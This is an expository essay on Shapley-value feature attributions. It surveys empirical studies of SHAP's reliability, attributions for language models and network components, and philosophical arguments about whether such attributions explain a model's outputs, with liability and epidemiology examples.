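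Checking every possible input is impractical for large models. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a program that checks a sample of inputs instead. A set of feature values counts as sufficient if no sampled input with those values has a different prediction. Features that are irrelevant within the sample always get a score of zero. But when there are many features, few sampled inputs match any given set of values, so a set can count as sufficient merely because the sample contains no counterexample.

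*Towards Rigorous Explainability* compares nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets. It measures how closely their top-five rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the highest places. The paper describes the result as "essentially no correlation", but the figures vary widely. Average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset with 4 features, 0.70 on one with 6, 0.05 on one with 85, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only four features to rank. The two programs took similar time on most datasets, but on the images nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281.

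This comparison cannot show which ranking is better, because neither program's answers were checked against an independent standard.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Another way to test attributions is to control what a model can learn. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped identify dogs. In a second version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks.

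The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy was 0.92 when dogs had more watermarks than cats and fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both. If attributions showed which features were informative, the watermark should have stood out mainly in these networks.

The watermark stood out in the attributions for all of the networks. Clark and colleagues compared the average absolute attribution inside the watermark's area with the average over the whole image. For every network, the ratio was about 2 when a test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. For Gradient SHAP, a SHAP method for neural networks, the presence of a watermark explained 63% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2%. The other four methods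 gave similar results.

Reversing the colour scale, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But with Gradient SHAP, the watermark now reduced the attributions in its area instead of increasing them. This is probably because such methods multiply the model's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's distance from a baseline, as in the formula for linear models. If the baseline is zero, pixels with high numbers tend to get large attributions.

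The attributions in the experiment may still have described the networks correctly. A network trained without watermarks may respond to one, and a network trained with uninformative watermarks may use the watermarked pixels to correct for their effect, as with a suppressor variable. But someone looking for networks that rely on a watermark would see it highlighted both in networks that do and in networks that don't. Clark and colleagues tested only images, so their findings may not carry over to tabular data, where features have no visual prominence.

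### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Attributions do better when the test is to predict a model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned SHAP values for many training cases into a curve for each feature, by averaging the attributions of cases with similar values. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read off one number from each curve and added them up. They did the same with three other methods, on 13 real datasets and four types of model:

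| Method | What it records | Share of variance in the outputs reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each feature's attribution in each case | 0.80 |
| Accumulated local effects | Small changes in output as a feature moves, added together | 0.71 |
| Partial dependence | The average output when every case gets the same value of a feature | 0.70 |
| LIME | A simple model fitted around each case | 0.54 |

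When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along the SHAP curves, the score fell to −0.42, worse than always predicting the average. The curves therefore contain information about the models.

SHAP's lead depends on features being correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible approximation that has no interactions. In five simulated datasets with independent features, SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence, by 0.005.

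These results partly support the reply that real models are simpler than the impossibility theorem allows for, since sums of single-feature curves reproduced most of the models' behaviour. But the results rely on attributions for many cases, whereas the theorem concerns what we can infer from the attribution for a single case.

Good predictions also don't guarantee that the attributions credit the right features. For the two coins that always match, adding up the observational attributions predicts every real output perfectly, although half the credit goes to the coin the model ignores. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests on tree-based models, the interventional and path-dependent versions of SHAP had almost identical scores, so this test does not help us choose between value functions.

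Selbæk and Hammer compare their method to experiments in which people predict a model's behaviour from explanations, but note that their method measures what a formula can extract rather than what a person can understand. People may get much less from a chart. In an experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, fraud analysts and other reviewers became more confident but no more accurate when they saw explanations.

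### Running SHAP twice

Even a correct rule for interpreting exact attributions can fail if the software's estimates change from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. In one example, a network confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad credit risk. The top three features were loan size, loan duration and existing credit lines in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

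Disagreement varied greatly between datasets. With the same type of network on a large set of credit records, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Choosing the background more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the feature with the largest average attribution came first in about 96–97% of runs. But retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the small datasets than on the large ones.

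The attributions changed little in size, even when the rankings changed a lot. If several features have nearly equal attributions, a small error is enough to reorder them. A chart showing the range of each feature's attribution over several runs would make these near-ties visible, while a single ranked list hides them. A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation either. On the large set of credit records, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

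Summarising the background as a few typical cases, using k-means clustering, can make the rankings more stable. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs, but on the large credit dataset the top three often differed from the one calculated with the full background. The summary is a different background, with its own exact attributions. Fixing the software's random seed would also make a chart repeatable, but it would not bring the estimate closer to the exact attributions.

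## Attributions for language models and for the inner parts of networks

In a table of loan applicants, we can replace a left-out feature with values from the same column for other applicants. Words in a sentence aren't arranged in columns like this, so to measure what one word contributes, we have to decide how the sentence should read without it.

One option is to write the replacement by hand. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, used FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. It gave 0.94 to a sentence saying a company had reported strong earnings for this quarter. Their handwritten baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" got 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. This division seems right, but somebody has to write a baseline for every sentence, and even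 this short one is not quite grammatical.

Deleting words is easier to automate. But deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting "was" leaves an ungrammatical one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deletion can produce inputs unlike the training data, which is why many programs substitute a placeholder instead.

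The usual placeholder is a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) maintains that masking removes a word's meaning without creating an unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that whether this is true depends on how the model was trained. Masked-diffusion models learn to fill in masked words at every position, and so to treat a mask as missing information. Autoregressive models, which include most chatbots, predict each word from the words before it and have no such training, so a masked sentence is another off-manifold input for them.

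Images have the same problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out parts of the scan away from the tumour. They call this shift "missingness bias" and measure it by comparing how often the model gives each answer for complete and for partly hidden inputs. To reduce it, they keep the model unchanged and learn a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that its answers for partly hidden inputs better match its answers for complete ones. This improved SHAP's rankings on the brain scans, as the top-ranked patches alone preserved more of the model's original confidence.

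However, the attributions then describe the adjusted model. Some of the shift may also be reasonable, since "healthy" is the best guess if most patients are healthy and most of the scan is hidden.

### Words that change each other's meaning

Suppose a model rates the tone of a review that contains the words "not good":

| Words shown | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good" | +1 |
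| Both | −1 |

"Good" adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so its attribution is the average, 0. "Not" gets −1, the whole score. Yet hiding "good" would change the score from −1 to 0, even though its attribution is 0. The Harsanyi dividends describe the model better: +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair. Idioms are a more extreme case, since neither word in "green hand" means "beginner" on its own.

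Finding such interactions in a long text is hard, because 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made the search feasible by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. But SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 words, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

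Butler and colleagues reduced this roughly tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of words interacts strongly, the smaller groups made by dropping one word usually do too. In their tests on film reviews and captioned images, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller groups. Their program trains decision trees on the model's outputs for randomly masked texts and, like ProxySHAP, extracts the interactions from the trees.

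They tested the program on film reviews, two question-answering tasks and captioned images, with up to 512 inputs at a time. It reproduced the models' outputs about 15–25% better than a lasso that gave each input a single number. About 200 terms were enough for the reviews and the captioned images. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large.

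These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a short list of interactions. But random masks hide about half the words on average, so the tests measure how a model responds to texts with many words missing. Butler and colleagues also warn that their trees do worse when large interactions occur without smaller ones.

### Frames, questions and answers

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) calculated attributions for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The players were the video frames and the words of the question and answers. They replaced absent frames with black ones and absent words with blank spaces. They used 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets and sampled 5,000 coalitions for each question.

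When VideoLLaMA3, one of the stronger models, answered questions from the EgoSchema dataset, the video got 30% of the total credit (ignoring signs), the question 14% and the answer options 56%. On average, a word in the question or answer options got about three times as much credit as a video frame.

The low credit per frame is hard to interpret because neighbouring frames often look alike. Near-copies share credit, as with the payslip on the lender's form, so each frame can get little even if the video matters a great deal. Pollard and Wray avoided this problem by also hiding the whole video, question or set of answers. On 50 EgoSchema questions, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy was 70%. It fell by 26 points without the video, 48 without the answers and only 6 (three questions) without the question. The model could therefore mostly choose the right answer without seeing the question.

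Pollard and Wray suggest adding more wrong answers to make models rely more on the video, but this does not always work. With ten more, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on the EgoSchema dataset by 40 points instead of 26. On LVBench, the drop was 15 points instead of 20.

### Switching off parts of a network

The players can also be parts of the model itself. This use of Shapley values began in biology, where researchers disable part of an organism to find out what that part does. Disabling one part at a time often has little effect, because another part can do the same job. Alon Keinan and others therefore proposed multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in 2004. A coalition is the set of parts left intact, and its worth is how well the organism or network then performs.

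*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to a worm's ability to find chemicals that attract it. The study covered eight pairs of sensory neurons, which can be lesioned in 256 combinations. Experiments had tested 31 of these, and a statistical model predicted how worms would perform under the rest. One pair had a negative value, so worms did better on average without it. This fits other evidence that the pair helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

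Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders and showed how single lesions can mislead even in a network this small. Removing neuron 0 with all its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut.

The explanation was that neuron 0 stood for "do nothing". Another neuron excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting the self-connection made the player freeze, but also cutting the exciting connection let the player recover. Shapley values based on many combinations of lesions were high for the self-connection and negative for the exciting connection, which single lesions had not revealed.

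In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the method to a much larger network, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that detect visual patterns). Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. The calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing a single top expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

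Switching off a component is a real intervention. The rest of the network recalculates without it, so the removal causes any change in the output. A component that is active at the same time as an important one gets no credit if removing it never changes the output. The objection that attributions reflect mere association, as with home ownership and repayment, therefore does not apply here.

It still applies to component scores that involve no intervention. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates Shapley values for attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words. These values depend on how varied the heads' attention patterns are, alone and in combination, so a head can get credit for varied patterns that have no effect on the output.

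We also have to decide what "off" means. Butler and colleagues set a head's output to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou fixed a filter's output at its average. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which divides a head's importance among its three input channels, substitutes activity from a contrasting prompt. These interventions can give different values, and some may put later layers into states that never occur in normal use.

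### Two components that back each other up

Suppose components A and B each copy an input of 1, and the network outputs 1 if it gets a 1 from either of them. Compare this with a network that needs both:

| Working components | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The attributions are the same in both networks, but removing A alone has no effect in the first and destroys the output in the second. An engineer who wants to remove A therefore needs to know which network it is in. Reporting interactions would show the difference, because the pair's dividend is −1 in the first network and +1 in the second.

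Now suppose that B stays silent while A is working and takes over only if A fails. Every lesion gives the same result as in the "either is enough" column, so B still gets half the credit, although it does nothing in the undamaged network. We would have to record B's activity to find this out.

Real networks do compensate for damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites research on this "hydra effect" in language models, where removing one component may not change behaviour because others take over. Interactions between components also matter in practice. When Butler and colleagues removed attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B, they preserved more accuracy on history questions by considering interactions between heads than by choosing heads on their individual scores.

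*Dead Salmons* uses the "either is enough" network to show that redundancy is also a problem for methods that look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour. A alone reproduces every output, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, whereas a circuit containing only B would still output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so the correct circuit must include both. In a large network, we may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

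### Explanations of random networks

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. *Dead Salmons* argues that AI research has a similar problem. Feature attributions, searches for circuits and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

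Its remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. We choose a score for how well an explanation fits and count how many of the B copies score at least as high as the trained network. If k of them do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.048.

The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, were better than guessing at detecting whether film reviews were positive, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT.

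The test needs care when applied to attributions. The paper suggests scoring them by how well they match the actual effects of interventions. A random network also computes something, so an accurate method should describe its effects correctly too. A similar score on random networks would then show only that the method works on both, not that it is wrong about the trained one. The comparison is more useful for testing claims about learning, such as the claim that training has concentrated a skill in a few components.

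Fakhar and Hilgetag had already used a related control, feeding their game-playing network noise instead of the game, and found that no neuron made a notable contribution. Such controls can rule out some false discoveries, but they cannot show which of two backup components was responsible for an output.

### What component attributions leave out

Dixit and colleagues say that their method shows what each unit contributes but not how. Fakhar and Hilgetag make the same point. In their own study, they used the Shapley values to decide where to look, but they discovered the brake on neuron 0 by recording the neurons' activity and following the connections between them.

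Even a complete table of lesion results may not show how a network is organised. Suppose the output requires both components A and B. A might pass a signal to B, B might pass one to A, or each might send its own signal to the output. Removing either component stops the output in all three cases. To distinguish them, we could switch off A and check whether B becomes inactive, then do the reverse.

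A Shapley value also leaves out the order of events. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares a network to an orchestra. A musician's Shapley value is a single number for the whole performance, so it does not show when the musician played.

We can recover some of this information by changing what we measure. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* treats the activity of each brain region in turn as the outcome, and calculates how much every other region contributes to it over time. This shows which regions influence which others and when, but not what any region computes. Two regions could have the same influence on a third even if one added up its inputs and the other picked out the largest.

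## Does dividing credit explain anything?

Exact Shapley values from real interventions can still leave an engineer unsure how a network works. Several philosophers draw a broader conclusion, as Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, report. They think the term "explanation" is largely misplaced in explainable AI, because the outputs of its methods are nothing like the claims that make up a scientific explanation. For Shapley attributions, we can put the case as a short argument:

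1. An explanation of an output must say correctly how the output would differ for at least one other input.
2. An attribution is compatible with contrary answers to that question.
3. So an attribution alone does not explain the output.

The first premise comes from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation. On this account, to explain why a variable Y has the value y, we need a generalisation that relates Y to some variable X, together with the fact that X has the value x. The generalisation must correctly give y when an intervention sets X to x, and some different value, y′, when an intervention sets X to another value, x′.

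This requirement is easy to meet, because one alternative is enough and the generalisation need only be roughly right. "People with low debts score 90 with a job and 30 without one" explains the first lender's score of 90, although it covers only two of the model's four cases. The account also correctly implies that taking birth control pills doesn't explain why John Jones didn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

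In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) likewise requires an explanation of an algorithm to be causal. Watson adds that the explanation should suit the person who asks for it and pass severe tests.

### Explanations without counterfactuals

Räz (2024) argues in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that not every explanation involves a contrast. People who ask why they got a certain score may have no other score in mind. If the model is simple enough, such as a linear model with few variables, a description of it is a full answer. But this doesn't count against the first premise, because, as Räz also points out, a description of the whole model entails its output for every other input.

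Another of Räz's examples is harder to reconcile with the premise. Someone may ask only which input the model used. The answer is a single fact, but Räz counts it as a partial explanation because that input helped to determine the output. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded them as unemployed seems to learn why their score was low. This is probably because they already assume that a job would have raised it. Even if we accept the example, it does not show that attributions explain, because the input value printed beside the bar provides the explanation and the bar's length adds nothing to it.

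Attributions also fail to satisfy older theories of explanation, which do not require counterfactuals. Salmon's 1971 model would exclude some features that attributions credit. Hempel's theory requires us to deduce the score from laws. The applicant's score does follow from the chart, since 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, but none of these numbers is a law, and the software needed the score of 90 to calculate the bars. Páez argues that even a complete description of a network would fail Hempel's test, because laws have to be general and a network's weights are facts about one artefact.

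The philosopher David Lewis held a more permissive view, that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use this view to defend a new kind of Shapley value. They start with the effect of every group of causes Z on the outcome Y:

$$Y_{Z(u)}(u) - Y_{Z(u')}(u)$$

Here u is the actual case and u′ is another case from the population. The first term is the actual outcome, and the second is the outcome u would have had if the causes in Z had taken the values they have in u′. Lee and colleagues average over u′, then divide the joint effect among the causes by averaging over orders, as usual. They call the results counterfactual Shapley values.

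They also prove that the full set of group effects is enough to identify the causes of an event, and that none of these effects is redundant. Ten causes form 1,023 groups but have only ten Shapley values, so these averages cannot preserve all the information that the theorem shows is necessary.

The averages still guarantee that a variable gets zero if changing it could not have altered the outcome, whatever values the other variables had. This guarantee does not cover the pills, because they would have made a difference if Jones had been a woman. In the pregnancy model, they get the same −4.5 points as they did with SHAP. Lewis's view makes it easy for an attribution to count as some explanation, but this one gives credit to a fact that made no difference.

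### What a chart implies about other inputs

The second premise holds for many charts. AND and its additive look-alike have the same chart, and the impossibility theorems show that for rich classes of models, no rule for reading an attribution can reliably do better than guessing. But a chart does imply something about other inputs.

If the attributions are interventional, the base value of 45 is the average score we would get by replacing the applicant's whole form with a randomly chosen one. Together with the score of 90, this gives us two interventions with different results, which comes close to meeting Woodward's condition. But this comparison uses only the base value and the score, not the bars between them. If we changed the bars to +44 and +1, we would learn just as much about what happens when we replace the form.

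The bars also describe the effects of interventions, though unusual ones. If we take a random applicant's form and change its entries to our applicant's values, one at a time and in random order, changing the job entry raises the score by 25 points on average. This is a true causal claim about the model, much like a claim about a drug's average effect in a trial. But the average does not measure how much our applicant's score depends on the job, because in half of the orders the job entry changes while the debt entry still has the random applicant's value.

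We learn much more from the bars if we know the model is additive. Each interventional attribution is then the amount by which the output would fall, on average, if we replaced that feature's value with a random applicant's. To find the effect of losing a yes-or-no feature, we can divide its attribution by the share of applicants who lack it. If half of all applicants have no job, a bar of +25 for having one means that losing the job would lower the output by 50 points.

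So the second premise is false for additive models with yes-or-no features, as long as we know that the model is additive and how common each feature is. If a feature has many possible values, one bar gives only an average over the alternatives.

The chart does not show whether a model is additive. If our applicant assumed that the lender's model was additive, they would expect to lose 50 points without the job, or 40 with large debts. They would actually lose 60 and 50 points, respectively.

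The argument's conclusion still holds because it is about an attribution *alone*. We can turn an attribution into an explanation if we know enough about the model, but a model we know this well is often simple enough to describe directly.

### Why this score and not theirs?

The computer scientists Merrick and Taly read an attribution as a contrastive explanation of why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gives a chosen reference group. The choice of group matters. Lee and colleagues note that a good explanation of 2% economic growth may depend on whether we compare it with an expected 5% or with a country whose economy is shrinking.

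This reading works perfectly if the applicant and the reference case differ in only one respect. Our applicant scores 50 points more than someone with a job and large debts, and all 50 are attributed to the low debts. The attribution also matches the counterfactual, since low debts would raise the other person's score from 40 to 90.

Our applicant scores 70 points more than someone with neither a job nor low debts. The gap exists because our applicant has both and the other person has neither. Dividing the 70 points into bars of 40 and 30 does not add to this explanation. Someone who wanted to know more would learn more from the two intermediate scores, which are 40 for a job alone and 30 for low debts alone.

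Merrick and Taly's reading therefore gives a good reason to choose the reference group carefully and to report the difference from it, but not to split that difference equally when features interact. Comparing applicants can also leave out what most needs explaining. Räz suggests that people may do better to ask whether the lender should use a different model than to ask what they themselves should change.

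### Statistics and scientific inference

A less ambitious view is that attributions are summary statistics of a function. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg take this view when they compare explainable machine learning with applied statistics. A summary statistic can be correct and useful without being an explanation, just as an average income can be correct and useful without explaining anyone's income.

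In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) respond similarly to the complaint that SHAP is "wrong" because people can build models that fool it. They argue that a simple summary of a complicated model has to leave something out, and that SHAP is correct about the aspect it describes.

Freiesleben and König want researchers who propose a method to state its purpose, because different purposes need different outputs. Advice on how to get a loan should leave out age, since nobody can become younger, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs an explanation that includes it. They also want researchers to tell users what high, negative and near-zero values mean. This is difficult for Shapley attributions because a value of zero can arise in several different ways.

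A scientist may want to learn about the world from a model. The attribution method then needs a proof or a simulation that connects its output to some property of the data. Ewald, König and colleagues supply both for SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which divides a model's overall predictive performance among its features. Their proof assumes that we use the observational value function and that the model makes the best possible predictions, as measured by squared error or by cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Under these assumptions, a non-zero SAGE value means that the feature carries information about the outcome when we already know some set of other features. That set may be empty, and we cannot tell from the SAGE value which set it is.

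With cross-entropy, a value of zero means that the feature carries no information about the outcome, whatever else we know. Zero is less informative with squared error, because a feature can get zero even though it affects how widely the outcome varies around its average.

In their simulation, the outcome depended on two of five features. A third was closely correlated with one of those two, and the other two were near-copies of each other, unrelated to the outcome. Observational SAGE values correctly identified the first three. With the interventional value function, the results for a linear model were inconclusive, and most features got negative values. This was another case of the off-manifold problem, because the model had learned to subtract one near-copy from the other.

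These results let a scientist infer from Shapley values only that an association exists. To find out whether a feature is still informative when all the others are known, the scientist needs a single marginal contribution, which Ewald and colleagues recommend for that question. They also point out that scientists can answer such questions directly with ordinary tests of independence.

### Attributions as hypotheses

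An attribution that explains nothing by itself may still suggest an explanation. Boge and Mosig argue that such outputs can lead to scientific understanding if researchers combine them with background knowledge to form a hypothesis and test it on new evidence. In a good test, the predicted result should be likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if a rival is.

Their best example comes from drug research. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on two targets in the body from compounds that act on only one of them. In some of the dual-target compounds, the features with high Shapley values together formed the structure of caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which is further evidence that they relied on it. These results suggested the hypothesis that the caffeine structure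 causes a compound to act on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues then found an earlier study in which a different class of molecules containing caffeine acted on both.

Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left. This seems too strong, because a search for supporting studies is unlikely to find failures, and the misclassified compounds suggest that caffeine is not sufficient. Boge and Mosig describe a better test that compares a diverse group of compounds containing caffeine with a diverse group without it.

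That would be closer to the severe testing that Watson demands. In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Claims about a model are much easier to test this way. Suppose our applicant takes the chart to mean that losing the job would lower the score more than taking on large debts. Two runs of the model show that losing the job lowers it by 60 points and taking on the debts by 50, so the claim is true. Running SHAP again and getting the same bars would not be a severe test, because the bars would be just as stable if the claim were false.

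Watson also proposes "rational Shapley values", which take account of the user's preferences and beliefs when choosing the reference cases. In one example, Bert and Ernie have identical medical data and both want to reduce their risk of diabetes. Bert does not want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie does not want to eat less fat, so they get different attributions. Choosing reference cases this way makes a chart more likely to address the user's question, but the method still has to divide the result among the features.

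Páez would replace the word "explainable" with "understandable" and judge whether people understand a system by how successfully they use it. By that standard, the value of attributions has to be tested in experiments, such as the one with fraud analysts that found no gain in accuracy.

### When somebody has to pay

Sometimes the original question is how to divide a total. Suppose two factories discharge chemicals into a river. The first factory's discharge alone would have done $20,000 of damage and the second's alone $10,000, but the chemicals react and together do $70,000. A court has to decide how much each factory should pay.

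This is the same game as the lender's when we compare the applicant with someone who has neither a job nor low debts, so the Shapley values are $40,000 and $30,000. The economists Dehez and Ferey have proposed using the Shapley value to share liability among people who jointly cause harm. The axioms make good sense here:

- **Efficiency:** the victims should get full compensation, so the payments have to add up to $70,000.
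- **Null player:** a factory whose discharge never adds to the damage should pay nothing.
- **Symmetry:** the law should treat factories alike if they contribute alike. If one of them was reckless, the court can depart from symmetry and charge it more than half of the joint damage.
- **Additivity:** the factories should pay the same in total whether the court hears two farmers' claims together or separately.

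The result is also reasonable for each factory. The first pays more than the $20,000 of damage it would have done alone, and less than the $60,000 of damage the victims would have avoided if it had discharged nothing.

Before the court can divide the damage, it has to find out what each discharge would have done alone and what the two did together. Those findings explain the damage, while the shares only determine how much each party pays.

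Epidemiologists face a similar problem. The attributable risk of an exposure is the share of a population's cases of a disease that would not have occurred without it. Suppose smoking and asbestos both cause a disease, with these invented figures:

| Smoking | Asbestos | People | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,000 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 1,000 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 1,000 | 100 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 | 500 |

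Removing smoking would have prevented 540 of the 660 cases, so smoking's attributable risk is 82%. Removing asbestos would have prevented 440 cases, so its attributable risk is 67%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because removing either exposure alone would have prevented many of the same cases. Removing both would have prevented 620 cases, or 94%.

Land and Gefeller proposed using the Shapley value to divide such a total. Here it assigns 360 cases to smoking and 260 to asbestos, or 55% and 39%. These shares would be useful to a government that wanted the tobacco and asbestos industries to pay for treatment. They would rightly depend on how common each exposure is, because the bill is for this population's cases. But they would be a poor guide to prevention, since banning asbestos alone would prevent 440 cases, not 260.

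Most of these reasons do not apply to the lender's applicant. The 70 points, unlike the damages, do not have to be divided. A job and low debts have no claim to equal treatment, and the lender can change the number of players by adding a column for payslips. A clean river is the natural baseline for the damage because the law forbids the discharges, but no similar rule determines whom the lender should compare the applicant with.

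Features can stand for parties with a claim, though. Suppose the lender buys employment records from one company and debt records from another, and has promised them the extra profit from the data. The Shapley value then has much the same appeal as it does in court, because the money has to go to somebody, the companies can insist on equal terms, and neither should be paid for data that add nothing. But this game would divide the lender's profit rather than any applicant's score.
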